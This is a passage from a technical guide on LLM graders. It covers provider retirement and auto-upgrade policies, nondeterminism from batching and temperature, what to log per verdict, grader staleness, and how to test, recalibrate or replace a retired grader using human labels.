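- OnceCurrentVersionExpired keeps the chosen version until it retires, then moves the deployment to the current default.
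- NoAutoUpgrade never moves it, so the deployment stops working when the version retires.

If the customer sets nothing, the second option applies. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded Standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. A team that had chosen GPT-4o's August 2024 version as its grader and left the setting alone would have had GPT-5.1 grading under the same deployment name. This default makes sense for a chat product, where any answer is better than an error. A grading pipeline is usually better off with NoAutoUpgrade, because a failed request prompts someone to choose the next grader deliberately.

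Different companies can also retire the same snapshot on different dates. OpenAI will serve that August 2024 version of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, more than nine months after Azure's upgrade. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own dates, so Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. Moving to another host can therefore keep a snapshot available for longer, though the new host may run the model differently.

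The gap between providers is even wider for fine-tuned graders. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will stop working when its base model does, in January 2027. Microsoft retires fine-tuned versions on a separate schedule and plans to serve fine-tuned GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027.

A provider can also change its retirement policy after a team has built a pipeline around it. An undated earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, but the company now promises 60 days. The practice seems to have changed in mid-2025, when Anthropic gave just over six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June but 76 days for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of research assistants, retired on 30 November 2026 after two months' notice. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired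 models and hopes to make past models available again, but for now researchers can't use them to regrade anything.

A team can find out which version answered by reading the "model" field in responses from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* includes a "modelVersion" field, the time of the request and an identifier for the response. On Azure, a team can look up a deployment's version in the web portal or query it through Microsoft's API. A script that makes this query before each batch would have caught the move to GPT-5.1.

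### What varies when the weights are fixed

With the weights fixed, the same request can still produce different text. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the random seed, and M the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, including the inference software build, the GPU type and how the work is split across GPUs. T is a set of choices about how to carry out the arithmetic, and B is the state of the batch, meaning the other requests the server is processing at the same time. Pinning a snapshot fixes the weights in M. The user controls x and sometimes s, the provider controls D and T, and B depends on what other customers are sending.

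The batch matters because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts an explanation by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order of addition changes. The server groups requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects which kernel (a small GPU program that does the arithmetic) runs and how it divides up the sum. A grader's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. This is a better explanation than random timing on the GPU, which people often blame, because kernels typically give the same result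 every time for inputs of the same shape.

Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on SGLang, a widely used inference engine, changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Grading is a different task, but a grader that writes an explanation before its verdict is exposed in the same way. If rounding gave each token of a 200-token explanation a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, about 18% of explanations would change, and some of those would end in a different verdict.

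A system is batch-invariant if y stays the same for every possible B. Making each kernel add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch helps, but *Vosti* (2026) points out that the engine's scheduler and cache also determine which tokens the kernels process together. For example, an engine may group sums differently when it reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it reads all 150 at once, so the whole engine has to be consistent.

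The deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM, another common engine, are slow. In Xin and colleagues' tests, output tokens took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM, depending on the load. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on shared servers, one request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. It suggests this may be why engineers mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

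Newer designs are meant to keep the faster kernels. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding batches to a constant shape, since most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape. Detent instead fixes the few values that would otherwise make the engine's choice of kernel depend on the batch. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard engines. The designers measured this themselves on a small number of models, but the results suggest that the slowdown could soon be small.

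A team running its own open-weight grader can choose such a system, while an API user depends on the provider to do so. Even with such a system, the guarantee holds for only one deployment. Installing a new version of the engine or moving to another type of GPU changes D and can change the output, so a team that wants to repeat its verdicts exactly has to archive the inference software as well as the weights and keep access to the same hardware.

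Anthropic's documentation says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change even when the model itself is fixed, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behavior. The differences may well be minor for most users, but if a safety classifier started to block some descriptions of self-harm, a grader with criteria for crisis support would return no verdict on the outputs that matter most. Microsoft goes further, saying that security patches to its generally available models don't affect outputs. However, Chauvin and colleagues' survey recorded two suspected changes on four Azure endpoints, though their cause is unknown.

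### Why temperature zero is not enough

Much of the variation in verdicts comes from deliberate random sampling, which users can sometimes turn off. Tamba (2026, *Necessary but Not Sufficient*) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some items near the pass mark disagreed up to about half the time.

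Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts change less often but did not stop the changes entirely. In tests with models from two providers, verdicts still changed on one or two of seven borderline items, even when Tamba restricted the model to its single most likely token. Seven hand-picked items can't show how often verdicts on ordinary outputs would change, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a similar result for 29 questions on which a grader chose the better of two answers.

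| Grader | Verdicts that flip at temperature 1 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on seven of the questions. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) also found that lowering the temperature made scores from GPT-4o and Gemini more stable but had little or no consistent effect on two Claude models.

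Anthropic is also withdrawing the temperature setting. Its newer models reject any temperature other than the default, and the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 removes the parameter for every model. To keep using Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, a team therefore has to pin an earlier API version as well as the model ID. If it upgrades the API and deletes the parameter to stop the errors, its grader will start sampling at random, even though the model ID hasn't changed.

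Less randomness doesn't make verdicts more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models decide whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. They ran each model three times with identical settings and once with sampling turned off. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones.

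| Grader | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning sampling off gave about the same accuracy as one random run. It only hid the grader's uncertainty, because a borderline summary got the same arbitrary verdict every time. A majority vote was 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than no sampling, at three times the cost. Voting also makes verdicts steadier: for an output that passes nine times in ten, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while two majority votes of three disagree about 5%. It doesn't steady the verdict on an output that passes half the time. Adding more votes soon stops improving accuracy, because repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 grader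 scored 46.3% on a difficult dataset with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

### The record that makes a verdict traceable

Since pinning can't hold everything still, a team also needs to record the conditions under which it obtained each verdict.

| What to store | What it can reveal later |
|---|---|
| Requested and returned model IDs, with the host's name | A redirection, an automatic upgrade or a fallback model |
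| Date, time and response ID | Whether the verdict fell within a known incident |
| The full prompt as sent, including any system prompt | An edit to the criterion or the text around it |
| Decoding settings, defaults included, and the API version | A change in randomness |
| The raw output | What the grader actually wrote |
| Parser version, whether parsing succeeded, and any fallback rule that applied | A verdict that came from the software instead of the model |
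| Verdicts from reruns on a sample | The rerun floor at that time |

A team that runs its own weights should add the revision hash, engine version, numerical precision, and GPU type and count.

In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairing their weakest grader with a stronger one raised its accuracy by as much as 31.7 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the program's fallback rule rather than the debate, but they couldn't check because the program had kept no raw answers or parsing log. They therefore recommend that reports on graders include the parser's success rate, its fallback rule and the number of examples it could read, and that debate experiments also store the raw outputs and every intermediate verdict.

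Tamba recommends reporting, alongside the score, how often the grader gives different verdicts on the same output. Without that figure, readers can attribute a single pass or fail verdict entirely to the system being tested when it is partly due to chance. Even a government institute's evaluation tool can omit a basic part of the record, as aisev did by leaving the temperature unset.

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave these fields out. If each record takes eight kilobytes, the two million verdicts in a training run like Zhou and colleagues' would fill about 16 gigabytes. Privacy can be a better reason, since a full prompt may contain a patient's messages. In that case the team can restrict access to the records or delete them after a fixed period, but it won't be able to regrade the outputs whose records it deletes.

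### The case against pinning forever

A team with its own copy of an open-weight grader could in principle use it indefinitely. This would keep its scores comparable but also preserve the grader's faults. A team that had permanently pinned Gemma 3 would have missed its successor's improvement on flawed research proposals, although one that had pinned Mistral-Small 3.1 would have avoided a worse successor. In training, a fault does more damage the longer it remains, because every run against the same grader gives models another chance to learn what it wrongly rewards.

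Keeping an old grader also costs money. The team has to maintain hardware and software that can run it, while newer models may do the same work better or more cheaply.

The outputs also change as the models under test improve, so a fixed grader has to assess answers unlike those it was checked on. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well graders handle this, using questions with known answers, mainly olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each grader was given a question with one correct and one incorrect response, both from the same model, and had to pick the correct one.

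Singh and colleagues divided the models that wrote the responses into two groups. The weak group, which included Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The strong group, which included Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, solved 42% to 50%. They used three training methods to fine-tune three base models as graders, on responses from one group or the other. Let A(t, e) be the accuracy of a grader trained on responses from group t when it grades responses from group e. The table shows the results for the mathematics problems.

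| Comparison | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How an old grader copes with new responses | A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak) | Negative in all nine cases |
| What retraining on new responses adds | A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong) | Positive in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 percentage points |
| How a new grader does on old responses, compared with the old grader | A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak) | Small losses or gains, depending on the method |
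| How a new grader does on old responses, compared with new ones | A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong) | Negative in eight of nine cases |

The first result alone wouldn't prove that a grader goes stale, because stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The last result suggests this isn't the whole explanation. If strong models' responses were simply harder to grade, the newer graders should have done better on the weak models' responses, but they usually did worse. Graders evidently do best on the kind of response they were trained on.

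The benefit of retraining varied widely. The largest gain, 7.6 points, came from training a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of good and bad outputs. A related 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.3 points with the same method. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses only good outputs, produced small gains.

Singh and colleagues also tried training the old graders further on new responses. For two of the three models, this nearly eliminated the advantage of a grader trained from scratch on the new responses. For two of the three, it also made the grader more accurate on old responses than one trained only on new ones.

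They conclude that a retrained grader can directly replace its predecessor with little loss in performance. That conclusion is fair if performance means accuracy, but they did not report how many verdicts changed.

The study also simulated its timeline. The strong group included larger models as well as newer ones, so the results can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its ability. All the graders were fine-tuned to compare two answers to questions with a definite solution. A general-purpose model that reads a written criterion hasn't been trained on such a narrow set of responses, and it may lose accuracy more slowly. The study also found that graders usually did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the responses came from the same models, so a fine-tuned grader can lose accuracy because users ask new questions.

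These findings are a reason not to let one grader judge all new outputs indefinitely, but they are not a reason to delete it. A team can pin a grader for the length of a training run or a published comparison and set a date to check it against fresh human labels on recent outputs. If it no longer grades those outputs well, the team can stop using it for new decisions but keep it to reproduce old results. Keeping an open-weights grader requires only storage and occasional use of suitable hardware. A team can keep using a hosted grader only until the provider retires it.

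## How to replace a grader that is being retired

A team can compare a hosted grader with its successor only while the provider still serves both. For GPT-4.1 that means before 14 January 2027. The replacement has four steps:

1. Have the old grader score a sample of outputs twice, and save the outputs, scores, verdicts, prompt and parser.
2. Have the new grader score the same outputs twice with the same criterion, prompt and parser.
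3. Work out whether the new scores have shifted, changed order or stopped telling outputs apart.
4. Recalibrate, regrade or reject the new grader accordingly.

### What to save before the shutdown

Collecting the old grader's verdicts is more urgent than collecting human labels, because people can still label saved outputs after the grader is retired. The team should keep the raw scores as well as the passes and fails, since it may later want to change the pass mark. If the grader returns only "met" or "unmet", grading each output several times serves a similar purpose because it shows how often the output passes.

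The sample needs clearly good and clearly bad outputs as well as ordinary ones. Zhang and Yang checked this by drawing smaller sets from their 48 anchors. When they drew eight without regard to quality, 62% of the draws couldn't show whether the new grader separated good proposals from bad ones. When they drew 16 to 24 in fixed proportions, the smaller set matched the full set's diagnosis at least 94% of the time for Qwen and Gemma. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, whose result lay close to a threshold, agreement never rose much above 70%. To also estimate how many verdicts will change, a team needs hundreds of outputs.

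Holding back half of the sample also helps, because the team can then fit a correction on one half and test it on the other.

### A test with three outcomes

Zhang and Yang propose three checks, which a team should make in this order:

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half of the outputs get the same score, or separation between good and bad anchors is below 0.30 | Don't use the new grader |
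| Have ranks moved? | The rank correlation between versions is lower than either version's correlation with itself on a rerun | Regrade everything, or keep the old grader |
| Has only the origin moved? | Verdicts at the pass mark differ on more than 10% of anchors | Recalibrate |

The check for collapse comes first because a collapsed grader can look reliable on the other checks, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did by giving nearly every proposal the same score on each run. This concentration of scores is also a more dependable warning than low separation. Mistral's separation of 0.24 was so close to the 0.30 threshold that it fell below it in only 51% of trials when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors.

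A failed check applies to the combination of model and prompt that was tested. With a reworded prompt and a temperature of 0, Mistral-Small 3.2 would have narrowly passed. It gave its most common score to 50% of the anchors, and its separation rose to 1.64. A team can therefore try another prompt and repeat the test before looking for another model.

The rank check is harder to apply as written. Qwen's two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, so a team following the table would regrade everything. Yet Zhang and Yang treat Qwen as mainly an origin change and recalibrate it. OpenAI's models raise the same problem, with a correlation of 0.66 between versions and 0.82 between GPT-5.5's first and repeat scores of the pool. In their trials, Zhang and Yang used only the thresholds for separation and disagreement. With those two thresholds alone, a team would also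 recalibrate Gemma, although its ranks had clearly changed.

With enough outputs, almost any new version will agree with the old one measurably less than the old one agrees with itself when rerun. It is more useful to count how many more decisions change when switching to the new version than when rerunning the old one. How many extra changes are acceptable depends on what the decisions are for, so no single threshold fits every case.

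The published thresholds also deserve caution because Zhang and Yang formalized them after seeing some of the data. They later found that any disagreement threshold from 2% to 12% would have led to the same choices on the three open-weight updates. Those choices therefore didn't depend on setting it at exactly 10%, but three updates are too few to show that 10% suits others. The pairs from OpenAI and DeepSeek were a fairer check because the separation and disagreement thresholds were already fixed. Verdicts differed on 12.5% and 16.7% of anchors, separation stayed high, and the rule required recalibration both times. Nobody has yet tried the test on a real replacement with another company's model.

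If the second check fails and the old grader is about to be retired, regrading is the only option for a team that doesn't have the old grader's weights, because it can't keep using that grader.

### How well recalibration worked

Recalibration in these experiments means converting the old grader's scores to the new grader's scale, so that a team can compare stored scores with new ones. To keep applying the old standard to new outputs, the team would convert in the other direction or move the pass mark. Zhang and Yang fitted five conversions on 40 anchors, then measured how far the converted scores were from the new grader's actual scores on the rest of the proposals.

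| Conversion | Average error for Qwen, in points | Average error for Gemma, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 1.011 |
| Adding a constant | 0.872 | 1.195 |
| Straight line | 0.811 | 1.203 |
| Ordinal probit (a statistical model for ratings) | 0.811 | 1.207 |
| Isotonic (the best-fitting curve that never falls) | 0.853 | 1.367 |
| Matching percentiles | 0.872 | 1.329 |

For Qwen, the best conversions reduced the error by less than 3%. Adding a constant, the obvious remedy for an origin change, increased the error. For Gemma, every conversion did worse than leaving the scores unconverted.

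The anchors were part of the problem for Gemma. Gemma 3 had scored all of them between 6 and 8, so they didn't show how to convert lower scores. A straight line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5 and would turn an old score of 5 into 0.8. But better anchors would not have been enough. When Zhang and Yang fitted the line to 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, it still removed less than two-thirds of the gap between the versions' average scores in 77% of trials, compared with 23% for Qwen. For both models, even a line fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved.

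Recalibration improved selection more. Zhang and Yang simulated a team that can regrade only some proposals but wants the top 30% that the new grader would choose if it scored them all. The team uses new scores where it has them and converted old scores elsewhere. Zhang and Yang measured the match with F1, which is the share of proposals in common when two selections are the same size. On Qwen, isotonic conversion raised F1 from 0.777 to 0.833, a quarter of the way to a perfect match.

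The gain came from putting old and new scores on one scale so that the team could rank them together. If all the scores are old, a conversion that keeps their order can't change which proposals rank highest. This was the case in the trial with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, where F1, which Zhang and Yang had planned to measure, was 0.727 with and without conversion. In an analysis they added afterwards, conversion cut disagreement at the pass mark from 72 of the 220 proposals (32.7%) to 42 (19.1%), because it allowed for GPT-5.5 being stricter.

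If a grader returns only "met" or "unmet", the team has no pass mark to adjust. If the new grader is stricter than the old one, the team could grade each output three times and accept it if any run passes. An output with a 30% chance of passing a single run would pass 66% of the time. But outputs that the new grader always fails would still fail, and grading would cost three times as much.

### Why a conversion cannot restore reversed pairs

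In the earlier example of proposals scored on soundness and novelty, changing the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6 changed the order from A, B, C to B, A, C. A monotone conversion from old scores to new ones either preserves their order or reverses it, so it can produce A, B, C or C, B, A but not the new order.

The gap between the versions has a simple formula here:

old score − new score = 0.3 × (soundness − novelty)

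Proposal A, which is more sound than novel, loses 1.2 points, while Proposal B, which is more novel than sound, gains 1.2. The team can't tell from the old score alone which kind of proposal it is looking at, so it has to regrade them.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

A team that wants to know what share of outputs really meets the criterion doesn't have to convert one grader's scores into the other's. It can correct each grader against human labels. Sensitivity is the share of outputs meeting the criterion that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of the others that it fails. If p is the true share and q the measured pass rate, then

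q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The second term counts the outputs that pass by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and statisticians have long used it for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders. The table shows two graders assessing the same 1,000 outputs, of which 600 meet the criterion.

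| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Good outputs that pass | 540 | 480 |
| Bad outputs that pass | 80 | 20 |
| Measured pass rate | 62% | 50% |
| Corrected pass rate | 60% | 60% |

Without the correction, the product would seem to have become 12 percentage points worse. The correction shows that only the grader changed.

The formula corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. It can't be used to identify the 80 bad outputs that the old grader passed or the 120 good ones that the new grader rejects. If the team filters training data with the new grader, it still gets a different dataset, and in a training run each answer still gets its uncorrected reward.

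A grader's sensitivity and specificity apply only to the version tested, so the team has to measure them again after a replacement. It can do this by comparing the new grader's verdicts with the same human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs labeled by people, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers then applied a correction based on these rates to 65,704 pairs, and they acknowledge that this assumes the same error rates throughout. If they moved to GPT-5.5, they could reuse the 164 labels to measure the new grader's error rates. Li notes more generally that corrections of this kind treat a grader's errors as fixed.

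The labels also limit the precision. With n graded outputs, m₁ labeled examples that meet the criterion and m₀ that don't, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p²·sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

For either grader in the table, 1,000 graded outputs and 100 labeled examples of each kind give a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Labeling 200 randomly chosen outputs and ignoring the grader would give a margin of about 7. So with graders of this quality, the correction doesn't reduce the labeling needed for a single batch. It is worth doing if the same labels can be reused for many batches, or if the grader is more accurate. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95, the margin falls to about 5 points.

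*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a poor grader makes the correction unreliable because the denominator becomes small. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of nearly seven points in the corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of good outputs differs between the new batch and the labeled set, whereas some alternatives become biased. The correction does require the grader's error rates to stay the same. If the product starts making mistakes that are harder to spot, specificity falls and the team needs new labels.

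### What replaced the TruthfulQA graders

Researchers had to replace two widely used graders when OpenAI shut down Curie, the version of GPT-3 that both graders ran on. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the graders along with a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One grader was fine-tuned to judge truthfulness and the other to judge informativeness. The truthfulness grader matched human labels on 90% to 96% of validation answers, and on 89.5% of answers written by people.

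Different groups then chose different replacements. *LoFiT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, prompted the GPT-4 snapshot gpt-4-0314 and gave it the benchmark's reference answers. *TruthFlow* (2025), which proposes a way to make models more truthful, also used GPT-4 but with its own prompt. The Allen Institute for AI trained two new graders from the open-weight model Llama 2 7B (allenai, *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*). Truthfulness scores in different papers therefore came from different graders, even though the questions were the same. OpenAI has since shut down gpt-4-0314 too, but anyone can still download the Llama graders.

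It is less clear how closely the Llama grader matches the original. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) report "similar results" to the GPT-3 grader but give no figure. They also compared the Llama grader with their own human labels on 400 English answers and found a kappa of 0.71. If the grader passed about as many answers as the humans did, the two agreed on roughly 86% of them. This is lower than the original's 90% to 96%, but the answers came from newer models that write longer and more complex replies, so the new grader may not be the cause.

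allenai warns that its graders may fail on questions outside the benchmark, and translation exposed a similar weakness. On Basque answers the truthfulness grader's kappa fell to 0.20. A grader that Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained from Gemma 2, using translated examples as well as the English ones, reached 0.60 in Basque and 0.74 in English.

They had less success with informativeness. On answers from chat models, every grader they trained agreed very poorly with people, and many never marked an answer as uninformative. This is probably because chat models rarely give uninformative answers, so the test contained few failures. If nearly all of a team's recent outputs meet the criterion, checking a replacement on them will have the same problem, and the team should add known failures.

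The TruthfulQA graders could be replaced because the labeled examples used to train them were still available after the model was retired. Teams that have fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as a grader can train a replacement from an open-weight model if they still have their examples.

### Old verdicts or human labels

A successor trained or adjusted to match the old grader's verdicts has to imitate the old grader's mistakes too, unlike one trained on human labels. Whether the old verdicts or human labels are the better target depends on what the team will do with the successor's verdicts.

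Matching the old grader's verdicts makes sense when the team is halfway through a comparison and wants the remaining results on the same scale. Human labels are the better target when the verdicts decide what reaches users or enters a training set, because applying the written criterion correctly then matters more than agreeing with the old grader.

The two targets can conflict. Suppose that in the doctor example the new grader corrects 140 of the old grader's errors and introduces 30 new ones. Adjusting it until it matches the old grader would remove the 30 new errors but bring back the 140 old ones. The team's chart of pass rates would show no break, but replies telling people with chest pain to wait would still pass.

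For example, Gemma 4's scores agreed with human reviewers' soundness ratings better than did those of any other open-weight grader that Zhang and Yang tested, yet switching from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 replaced 39% of the proposals in Gemma 3's top 30%. A team would reject Gemma 4 if it wanted to preserve Gemma 3's selections, but adopt it if it wanted to select proposals that reviewers consider sound. A failed rank check means that old and new scores aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show which grader is better.

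Matching the new grader can conflict with human judgment too. In the simulation with Qwen, a more elaborate statistical method that regraded 80 to 150 proposals reached an F1 of 0.901 to 0.944, compared with 0.833 for isotonic conversion. But the average reviewer soundness of the proposals it selected was 0.46 points below that of the best possible selection, compared with 0.32 points below for isotonic conversion.

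A team that chooses human labels also has to reset any pass-rate limits. Suppose it used to release a product when 70% of outputs passed under the old grader in the table. Given that grader's error rates, a measured pass rate of 70% means that 71% of outputs truly meet the criterion. The new grader would pass only 59% of the same outputs, so keeping the 70% limit would unintentionally require a much better product. If the team also wants to reword the criterion, it should do so separately and regrade the saved outputs between the two changes, so that it can tell whether a verdict changed because of the wording or the grader.
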